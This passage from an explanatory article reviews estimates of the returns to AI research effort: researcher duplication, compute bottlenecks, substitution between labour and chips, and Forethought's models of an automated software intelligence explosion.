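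With these exponents, doubling the number of researchers raises yearly output by 74%, while doubling computing power raises it by only 15%. Douglas and Verstyuk still agree with the common view that cheaper computing has driven most of the progress in AI, because computing power has grown so much faster than the workforce. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade, which is enough to double yearly output with an exponent of 0.2. AI papers and patents have grown at about this rate. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that skilled researchers will matter more as improvements in computing slow down.

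Douglas and Verstyuk compared their model with papers, patents, chess ratings and several measures of machine-learning performance, some going back five decades. The model explains 66% to 93% of the variation, which is respectable for a formula with one free parameter, though series that rise steadily are fairly easy to fit. Performance on machine-learning tests has doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers or patents. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of all computing power has grown, whereas their model holds that share constant. Nvidia's revenue was equal to 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 and 18% in 2022.

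It would be a mistake to use 0.8 as λ in the central equation. The model assumes that the two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs always doubles output, which rules out duplication across the whole field. It also has no term for rising difficulty. The payroll share comes from research firms in general, whereas Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing AI models. By the same reasoning, the exponent on researchers would be about a third, and doubling them would raise output by only 26%.

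### Asking the researchers

In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how much less AI capabilities would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much research effort, for instance 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000. The median answer was 30% less progress. Seventy-one people answered this question, as each participant received a random three of five questions about different inputs.

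The same question appeared in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 738 respondents, though only some received each question. The median answer fell slightly, to 25%. In both years, respondents judged halving the number of researchers to be a smaller loss than halving funding, work on datasets or algorithmic progress.

If progress means the growth rate and difficulty has no effect on it, each of these answers implies a value of λ. Keeping 70% of progress with half the effort implies a λ of 0.51, and keeping 75% implies 0.42. Both are well below the 0.8 in Douglas and Verstyuk's model, which would predict 43% less output from half the effort.

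The conversion is less reliable than it looks, because a smaller team would also have spent the decade on easier problems. Suppose software improved 100-fold over the decade, β is 0.5, and respondents count progress in doublings. A loss of 30% would then require a λ of about 1.2, so the same answer can imply either heavy duplication or none. The survey doesn't show which reading is right, because participants were told to use whatever notion of progress came naturally to them.

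Some participants may also have misread the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Halving research effort was again among the changes with the smallest estimated effect, but far more people than expected answered 0% or 100% to the questions about inputs, and Grace and colleagues suspect they misunderstood. The 2016 wording gave 20% and 50% as sample answers, which may have pulled the median towards that range.

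The hardware question involved a larger reduction than the question about halving the number of researchers. Participants imagined that the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, so that by the end of the decade a dollar bought a quarter as much computing as it really did. The median answer in 2016 was 50% less progress. Spread evenly over two halvings, that is 29% for each, almost the same as for halving the researchers. In 2022 the median for hardware was 60%, or 37% per halving, so by then respondents rated computing as more important than researchers.

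### A workforce that grows several-fold a year

All these estimates come from a world in which research effort grows slowly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They argue that once the combined cognitive work of AI systems rivals that of humanity, total research effort will grow about as fast as AI research effort. After that point, AI research effort grows fivefold a year in their conservative scenario and 25-fold a year in their aggressive one. They think AI will likely bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

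The central equation allows a rough check. Here, a century of progress means what human researchers would achieve if their effort grew by 5% a year for 100 years, and the faster-growing workforce is assumed to start from the same level of effort. Both workforces must then accumulate the same total of L^λ over time, so the comparison depends on λ but not on β. The table gives illustrative results.

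| Duplication parameter (λ) | Effort grows fivefold a year | Effort grows 25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.5 | 7.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 0.25 | 10.9 years | 6.3 years |

The claim holds even if a good deal of research is duplicated, and fails only in the conservative scenario, with a λ of about 0.25. But at fivefold a year, research effort would rise more than 4,000-fold in the 5.2 years of the first row. No field has ever expanded so quickly, so there is no record of how λ behaves over such a range. The calculation also treats an AI researcher as equivalent to a human one and has every kind of research speed up together. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect much less acceleration in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive, than in mathematics and computer science.

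## How large are the measured returns to research effort, and how far do they depend on computing power?

The forecast of a century's progress in a decade relied on an assumed value of λ, and nobody has measured λ for AI research with much confidence. Most studies instead estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Forecasters care most about whether r is above one, because above roughly that level AI systems could keep accelerating their own improvement.

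Measuring λ and β separately requires periods when effort grew unusually fast or slowly. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy from 1948 to 2014 and found almost no such periods. Productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. The best estimate of r is about 0.25, but the data don't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect. More researchers plausibly raised American productivity, but support for that claim has to come from other evidence.

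### Estimates from chess and other software

Chess programs offer better data. Erdil and colleagues studied the progress of Stockfish, an open-source program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its playing strength into efficiency, counting every 99 rating points gained as a halving of the computing power needed to play equally well. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's shared testing platform, which is closer to a count of experiments than of researchers.

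The number of tests didn't rise in step with efficiency, so the two parameters could be estimated separately. The estimates are about 0.39 for λ and about 0.48 for β, which makes r about 0.83. On these figures, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by 28%.

Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests would have given an r of 2.4, far above the estimate of 0.83. This shortcut is reliable only once a field has settled into its long-run growth rate. With an r of 0.83, tests that increase by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%, so Stockfish was improving much faster than it could sustain. A young field can appear to have high returns for the same reason, while researchers are still making the easy discoveries.

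The chess estimate isn't precise enough to show that r is below one. Developers may also test more or less depending on how promising the next improvements look, and Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for this.

For four other kinds of software they had only an average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. A single growth rate can't determine both λ and β, so they started from a range of possible values, with r anywhere from about 0.03 to 37, and used the growth rate to narrow it. The table gives their results with 90% ranges. The range for chess is approximate, calculated from the published standard error.

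| Software | Period | Measure of effort | Returns (r) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess program | 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

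The highest figure, for SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions), is one of the least well supported. Erdil and colleagues inferred the solvers' rate of progress from another paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models, measuring effort by the number of relevant papers. Their central estimates of r are above one for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its whole 90% range is above one. Ho and Whitfill devote much of the essay to reasons why these estimates, which look like good evidence for high returns, should not be taken at face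 value.

### What the counts leave out

Counting papers is a poor way to measure the work that goes into a language model, because much of that work consists of training models and never leads to a publication. Counting a laboratory's staff leaves out the people elsewhere whose ideas its researchers use. Ho and Whitfill point out that residual connections, which let information skip layers of the network and are common in language models, owe a lot to computer vision. OpenAI has also built on academic research.

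The choice of which researchers to count matters because laboratories have grown much faster than universities. Suppose software triples every year while a laboratory's staff doubles. Dividing software's growth rate by the staff's, both in log points, gives an r of about 1.6. If the whole field that supplies the ideas grows half as fast as the laboratory, r is about 3.2. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count would probably raise their estimates for this reason. But a broader count includes many researchers whose work has no bearing on language models, and the data don't show which ones to leave out.

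The separate estimates of λ are another reason for caution. Erdil and colleagues' central estimate is 1.4 for computer vision and 2.1 for SAT solvers. Taken literally, these values mean that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, although duplicated work should make it less than double. Ho and Whitfill accept that the individual estimates of λ and β are unreliable, but hope that the errors largely cancel in the ratio.

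The measure of software has weaknesses too. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. If progress accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the average would not show it. Their calculation for OpenAI may also mix different periods, because it combines staff numbers from after November 2022 with published rates of efficiency improvement, the best known of which comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. If software has improved faster since then, dividing the old rate by recent staff growth makes r too low.

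Better data could account for much of the progress that these studies credit to algorithms, as it did in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments. This would weaken the case for rapid self-improvement if good data comes mainly from people or from a finite stock of text. It would matter less if AI systems could supply the data themselves, for example by filtering text or writing new practice problems. Ho and Whitfill want controlled experiments on this because published papers rarely test changes to the algorithm and the data separately.

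### Computing power as a second input

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and laboratories have bought computing power even faster than they hired staff. An estimate that counts only people therefore attributes to researchers progress that the extra computing power made possible.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several uses of computing power and note that a shortage for any of them could hold back progress. Researchers use experimental compute to test new algorithms, inference compute to run the AI systems that help with research, and training compute to turn better algorithms into better systems. The published estimates of r deal mainly with experimental compute.

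Ho and Whitfill tried to include computing power for OpenAI. They estimate that the software level grew by 110 log points a year, or threefold. Staff grew by 85 log points a year (2.3-fold) and computing power, estimated from spending, by 130 (3.7-fold). To combine staff and computing power into one measure of research input, they needed a weight for each.

They took the weights from each input's share of spending, as Douglas and Verstyuk did. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so computing power made up 59% of the total. An adjusted calculation, which counts only research staff but includes their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, gives about 75%. They settled on a figure in the middle, about two thirds. The rest is arithmetic:

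growth of research input = ⅔ × 130 + ⅓ × 85 = 115

r = 110 ÷ 115 = 0.96

With staff as the only input, r would have been 110 ÷ 85, or 1.3. Including computing power lowers the estimate to just below one.

The figure of 0.96 applies when staff and computing power grow together. If computing power stays fixed, 1% more researchers add only a third of 1% to research input, so the return to labour alone is a third of 0.96, or 0.32. This lower figure is relevant when AI systems supply more and more research labour on the same chips. Forethought simulates this case, with labour rising in proportion to the software level and constant compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill note that the same correction also brings their central estimates from paper counts below one.

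To sustain the running example's progress of 1% a month for 30 years, staff and computing power would each have to grow by about 1.05% a month, and would end up about 43 times as large. If computing power stayed fixed, staff would have to grow by 3.1% a month and would end up about 80,000 times as large.

The estimate of 0.96 for r changes little with the weight given to computing power. A weight of 59% gives 0.99, and a weight of 75% gives 0.93. The estimate is a little more sensitive to staff growth. A later paper that Whitfill co-wrote cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, which would raise r to 1.07. The 0.96 figure is therefore not evidence that r is below one when both inputs grow.

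The finding that the return to labour alone is below one is more robust. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, that return would exceed one only if labour's weight were above about 84%. Even the weights in Douglas and Verstyuk's model, 80% for labour and 20% for computing power, would give a return of 0.94. But these calculations assume that the weights stay the same however scarce computing power becomes relative to labour.

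### How easily can researchers replace experiments?

Fixed weights are a special case of a more general formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution. In that function, research input is

F = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is computing power for research, L is labour, and γ sets the weight of computing power at the starting point. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to one with fixed weights, like Ho and Whitfill's. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so a laboratory with enough researchers could do without more chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and if computing power is fixed, adding labour cannot raise F above a certain limit.

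The table gives illustrative calculations of how much faster research would go with more labour and the same computing power. They assume equal weights at the start and no duplicated work (λ = 1).

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Twice the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 298 times | No limit |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 30 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 1.40 times | 10 times | 32 times |
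| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |

Doubling the labour has almost the same effect for every σ from 0.83 to 2.58, but with 900 times the labour the results differ by a factor of about 30 across that range. A laboratory that doubled its staff and carefully measured the result would therefore still have little idea what a vast AI workforce would achieve. In the running example, with β at 0.5, the original team makes software 7.8 times as good in 30 years. A team with 900 times the labour would make it about 21 times as good if σ is 0.5 and about 375 times as good if σ is 0.83.

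In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate σ for the leading laboratories. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each observation, they estimated the company's headcount, average wage, computing power for research, and the price of that computing power.

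Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs should raise its computing power per employee by σ per cent. They found a rise of 2.58%, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. If labour and computing power were complements, that share would have fallen.

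Researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those have become more expensive as the models have grown. In the other version of their model, Whitfill and Wu therefore measured experiments by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a larger share on them, which suggests that extra researchers couldn't replace experiments. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would add nothing without more experiments.

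Evidence from the same laboratories thus supports almost opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need raw computing power or near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the version with raw computing power were right, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, but it changes the estimate completely.

The version with near-frontier experiments also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so it isn't very impressive that the equation explains 98% of the variation.

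The result for substitutes is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowers σ from 2.58 to 1.49, and calculating the price of computing power differently lowers it to 0.89. In each of these checks, the near-frontier version still gives a value near or below zero. Whitfill and Wu also report similar results when they calculate research compute differently, but they don't describe the alternative, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on the fixed one-third ratio.

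Better historical data would help, but Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments. One experiment could randomly assign researchers different amounts of computing power to measure how much a shortage reduces their output. Another could test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, though only companies with enormous computing resources could run it at full scale.

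### Is a low limit on the speed-up believable?

If σ were as low as 0.1, unlimited labour of any quality would speed up research by only 8%. This is hard to accept, because researchers far better and faster than today's would surely speed it up more than that by noticing mistakes earlier and choosing better experiments.

Moderately strong complementarity allows a much larger speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with ρ at −0.2 (σ of 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. This limit would still eventually end any self-sustaining acceleration, but only after progress had become extremely fast. The limit depends heavily on how scarce computing power already is. Giving computing power a weight of two thirds instead of one half reduces the maximum speed-up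 at the same σ from 32-fold to about eightfold.

Laboratory spending is evidence against a very low σ for raw computing power. Computing power per researcher has grown enormously since 2014. If researchers and computing power were strong complements, researchers should by now have far more computing power than they can use, and laboratories should spend most of their research budgets on salaries. But OpenAI spent more on research compute than on salaries in 2024. This argument is much weaker against the near-frontier version, because experiments have grown along with budgets.

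Better algorithms may also ease the shortage of computing power. Forethought argues that they have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could take less and less time as software improves. A laboratory with fixed computing power could then run more and more experiments of a given quality.

Whether this works depends on which experiments researchers need. If a laboratory wants to train models of a fixed standard, halving the computing power each one needs lets it train twice as many. If it instead uses the gain to train a better model with the same computing power, an experiment close to that model's size needs as much computing power as before. In defining their second measure of research input, Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithmic progress improves research compute and training compute equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments does not change.

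Some evidence suggests that large experiments are hard to avoid. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports that researchers at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also need the most computing power to discover and confirm. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of Transformers and LSTMs fits this pattern, since the Transformer's advantage was much smaller in small models. A laboratory limited to small experiments might therefore have underestimated the Transformer's importance.

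The central equation also puts no upper limit on the speed of progress. It predicts almost instant progress if the research workforce is large enough, even though some experiments have to follow others. Ho and Whitfill describe a fix proposed by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current software level limits how much extra research effort can achieve at once. This is more realistic, but it adds parameters that can't be estimated precisely from existing data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model, so its results apply only where computing power isn't the bottleneck.

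### What if computing power grows more slowly?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the opposite simplification, treating experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic research. The paper applies its model to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR found that the horizon for 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

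In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, the product of training compute and the software level. Software grows r times as fast as experimental compute once it has settled into its long-run pace. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate g, effective compute therefore grows at (1 + r) · g, and

growth of time horizon = e · (1 + r) · g

where e is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute. If the growth of computing power halves, the growth of the horizon halves too, and its doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen. A slowdown does double damage here, because it reduces both the size of training runs and the number of experiments that improve the algorithms.

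This requires e to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested that assumption on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. The horizon rose by a roughly constant percentage for each 1% increase in computing power, over about four orders of magnitude. The rise levelled off somewhat among the largest models, but less so after a correction for how efficiently developers divided computing power between model size and training data. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two families are thin evidence, and they estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores.

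The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power up to 2030 and assumes that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate. In these projections, computing power grows at about its historical pace until around 2028 and then more slowly. In the forecast, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after growth has slowed.

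The forecast starts from the average trend over 2019–2025, so its dates will be too late if progress had already sped up by the end of that period. It also can't show whether AI researchers could make up for slower growth in computing power, because the model assumes that they can't. When Whitfill and colleagues let human researchers contribute as well, halving the growth of computing power reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They mistakenly gave labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to computing power, but reversing the weights only changes the reduction to about 47%.

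### What AI researchers expect from abundant labour

Researchers who run AI experiments should have some idea how much more they could do with the same computing power. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that every employee had been replaced by 30 digital copies. Each copy has the same skills as the original and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Its computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at the usual rate, and it has enough additional computing power to run the copies.

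The researchers thought progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast, but emphasised their uncertainty. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said computing power was already the bottleneck, because a backlog of experiments was waiting to run.

These answers can be roughly compared with the formulas if we treat all AI progress as software progress and ignore duplicated work. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, 900 times the labour speeds up research by the cube root of 900, or about 9.7-fold, which is well within the researchers' range. With equal weights, speed-ups of 2 and 20 correspond to σ values of about 0.5 and 0.93. The answers suggest that researchers see labour and computing power as complements, but much weaker ones than the near-frontier estimate implies.

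The researchers disagreed most about how much better experiments could become. Some thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits any further improvement. Others expected large gains from AI systems that had read the entire research literature, monitored every run and stopped failing ones early. One suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing experiments better could help a great deal. Subtle bugs, including confused research questions, also waste experiments, and one researcher expected that avoiding them would significantly improve efficiency.

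Small experiments would gain the most from abundant labour, because writing their code often takes longer than running it. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to guide a model's training, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A laboratory that tested it only on the smaller models could have abandoned one of the main techniques behind ChatGPT.

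Some kinds of work need relatively little computing power at any scale. The researchers mentioned better prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. One researcher proposed having huge numbers of AI workers solve problems together, then training the next model on their solutions. But in robotics, a lack of data from the physical world would hold back even a very large workforce.

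The sample was small and biased, with five people from the interviewers' own professional networks. Forethought thinks these five best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews also date from March 2024, when AI systems did much less of the work in AI laboratories, so the researchers had little experience of what such systems do well or badly.

Several of them doubted that computing power would grow only at its usual rate in such a scenario. A company with so much labour could use it to design better chips, or to earn money and buy more chips. Assuming fixed computing power therefore helps isolate the effect of software, but may be too pessimistic for a forecast over several years.

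## What changes when AI systems do the research themselves?

A company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of AI researchers at once. If better software halves the computing power each of them needs, the company can run twice as many, and all of them can work on the next improvement. Research effort then grows with the software level instead of with the company's hiring.

To put this into the central equation, replace L with K · A. Here K is the fixed computing power that runs the AI researchers, and A measures how many of them each unit of it supports:

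rate of change of A = δ · (K · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · K^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate. If A starts at 1 and g is the starting growth rate, then

growth rate of A = g · A^(λ−β)

A 1% improvement in software now adds 1% more researchers, which speeds progress up by λ per cent, but it also makes the remaining problems harder, which slows progress down by β per cent. If λ is larger than β, r is above one and growth keeps accelerating. If they are equal, r is one and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, r is below one and growth slows down, even though AI systems do all the research.

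The table applies this to the running example, with β at 0.5 and progress that starts at 1% a month.

| Who does the research | Returns (r) | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team of fixed size | any | 2.6 times | 4.8 times | 7.8 times |
| AI systems, λ = 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.1 times | 8.6 times | 21.6 times |
| AI systems, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 3.3 times | 11.0 times | 36.6 times |
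| AI systems, λ = 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 times | 15.6 times | 86.7 times |
| AI systems, λ = 1 | 2 | 6.3 times | infinite after 16.7 years | – |

Even when r is 0.8, the AI workforce produces software nearly three times as good as the human team's, because the workforce keeps growing while the problems get harder.

### Why the starting rate matters as well

When r is above one, the solution of the equation is

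A = 1 ÷ (1 − (λ − β) · g · t)^(1/(λ−β))

The bracket reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, after 1 ÷ (g · (λ − β)) months. Software can't become infinitely good, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

That date can be decades away. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of software raises the growth rate by only about 7%. If progress starts at 1% a month, A becomes infinite after 1,000 months, or 83 years. Halfway through, software is about 1,000 times better than at the start but improves by only 2% a month. If progress starts at 10% a month, A becomes infinite after 100 months.

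A fast start can therefore matter more than having r above the threshold. Suppose one company's software initially improves by 10% a month with r at 0.8, so its progress slows from the first month, while a rival's initially improves by 1% a month with r at 1.2. The rival needs 75 years to catch up, by which time both have made their software ten billion times better.

Full automation could greatly raise the starting rate. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that the computing power needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first AI systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, ten million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand people.

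### Forethought's case that r could be above one

In the same Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the feedback by having AI systems write the papers in their example of rising difficulty. At first, one system writes one paper a month, so a doubling that needs two papers takes two months. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many systems. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, it takes 50% longer, and progress slows towards a halt. But if each needs only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and even infinitely many doublings would take only eight months in total.

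Researchers can estimate which case is more likely before AI systems take over the research, because r also describes human research. Forethought relies mainly on estimates of r from paper counts, and most of these are above one. It also gives a rough estimate of around 4 for algorithms in general, because the median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Forethought calls the assumptions behind this estimate questionable.

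It then raises its estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the initial training, and by up to another factor of two for new capabilities, which efficiency data don't measure. This gives an r of about 1 to 4. Finally, it lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because computing power grew throughout the historical record but stays fixed in this scenario. Forethought concludes that self-sustaining acceleration is "at least decently likely", though the range includes values well below one.

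One of its reasons for not lowering the estimate further is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This is good evidence that researchers can forecast how a known method will scale, but weaker evidence that they can discover new methods in small experiments, because methods such as the Transformer show much less of their advantage at that scale.

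Forethought also calculates how long later doublings would take for different values of r if the first took a month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times better in just under a year. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

These figures leave out duplicated work. When it is included, each doubling takes 2^(λ·(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With r at 3 and λ at 0.3, the second doubling would take about 26 days instead of 19. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but λ also affects how quickly that happens.

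Training time is another possible obstacle, because the most powerful models take months to train. Forethought answers that developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for example with better prompts or scaffolding, and that they can make training runs shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to shorten a two-month run and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. Companies would also have good reason to choose shorter runs if their models were going out of date within weeks. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though it regards the question as open.

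### Simulating a software explosion

Five months later, Forethought published Davidson and Thomas Houlden's simulation of what would happen after full automation. The simulation uses the scenario from Forethought's interviews, with 30 times as many researchers, each working 30 times as fast. Computing power stays constant, and labour and experiments each have a fixed weight of one half, so the threshold depends on (λ/2)/β. In this subsection, r means that ratio, which is the lower return to research labour alone.

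Three inputs largely determine the results:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research labour (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up comes from several rough estimates. The estimates of the five researchers interviewed for Forethought's earlier study averaged a fivefold speed-up of all AI progress, which means tenfold for software if software accounts for half of the total. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. The AI 2027 project, which forecast rapid AI progress in detail, asked researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of the computing power. They said 40%, which led to an estimate of 21-fold.

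Forethought also calculated the speed-up from its own model. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8-fold, because much of their work overlaps. Making each one 30 times as fast speeds up progress another 5.5-fold, for a total of about 15-fold. Forethought chose a lower median estimate of 8, partly because less capable AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements by then.

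The estimate of r starts from the figure for computer vision and goes through five adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger computers on which new algorithms might work | 1.7 |
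| Progress before full automation uses up easy improvements | 1.2 |

The final r of 1.2 is close enough to one that a single adjustment can change the result. Forethought doubled r to account for better capabilities, a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. A factor of 1.7 would give a final r of about 1.02, and 2.5 would give 1.5.

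The adjustment for experiments matters even more. Forethought reduces r by a quarter, arguing that growing computing power hasn't let laboratories run more experiments close in size to their best models. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply a reduction of about three quarters, from 1.3 to 0.32. With that reduction, the same series of adjustments would give a final r of about 0.4, the bottom of Forethought's range.

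Forethought estimates the room left for improvement by listing ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people. The brain may have far too little data for its size, and correcting that could bring a 10-fold to 100,000-fold gain. Better teaching material could bring a 3-fold to 300-fold gain, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a 3-fold to 100-fold gain. With several smaller items, the total is 4 to 14 orders of magnitude beyond human learning. Forethought lowered the upper figure to 10 because some gains may overlap.

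The simulation draws random values for these inputs and for duplication, then calculates how long each doubling takes. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress happen in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years happen in that time. In about 40%, three years of progress happen in four months. A "year of AI progress" means a year at recent rates, including gains from computing power. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software, so three years of AI progress in one year requires six years of software progress.

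Two variants give similar odds of fitting three years of progress into one year. In the first, developers use part of each software improvement to shorten training runs, which hardly changes the results. In the second, AI systems gradually speed up research before they can do all of it. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32% in this second variant, but Forethought also used more optimistic inputs for it.

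Much of the 60% comes from the assumed initial speed-up. At the median values, software doubles every 11 days at the start, compared with every three months before automation. If it kept that pace for a year, AI would make four years of progress. Feedback adds very little. In a rough calculation with the median inputs, progress is never much more than a third faster than at the start, and the year's total is a little over four years. Without feedback, making three years of progress in one year requires at least a sixfold initial speed-up, and about 60% of Forethought's assumed range is above that.

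Forethought also estimates a chance of about 60% that progress accelerates at first, and this estimate likewise follows from the range it chose for r. These percentages reflect its uncertainty about the inputs and have no track record. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, uses the phrase "garbage in, garbage out", and says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

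### Measuring the feedback through capability

Both Forethought reports convert new capabilities into an equivalent number of extra AI researchers, and nobody knows the right exchange rate. Cunningham and colleagues instead follow the feedback through its separate steps. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better software. The strength of the feedback is the product of the elasticities along this loop. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the product has to exceed one:

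returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software on capability > 1

In the simple model at the start of this section, a 1% improvement in software always increases research effort by 1%, so the last two terms multiply to one and the condition reduces to r > 1.

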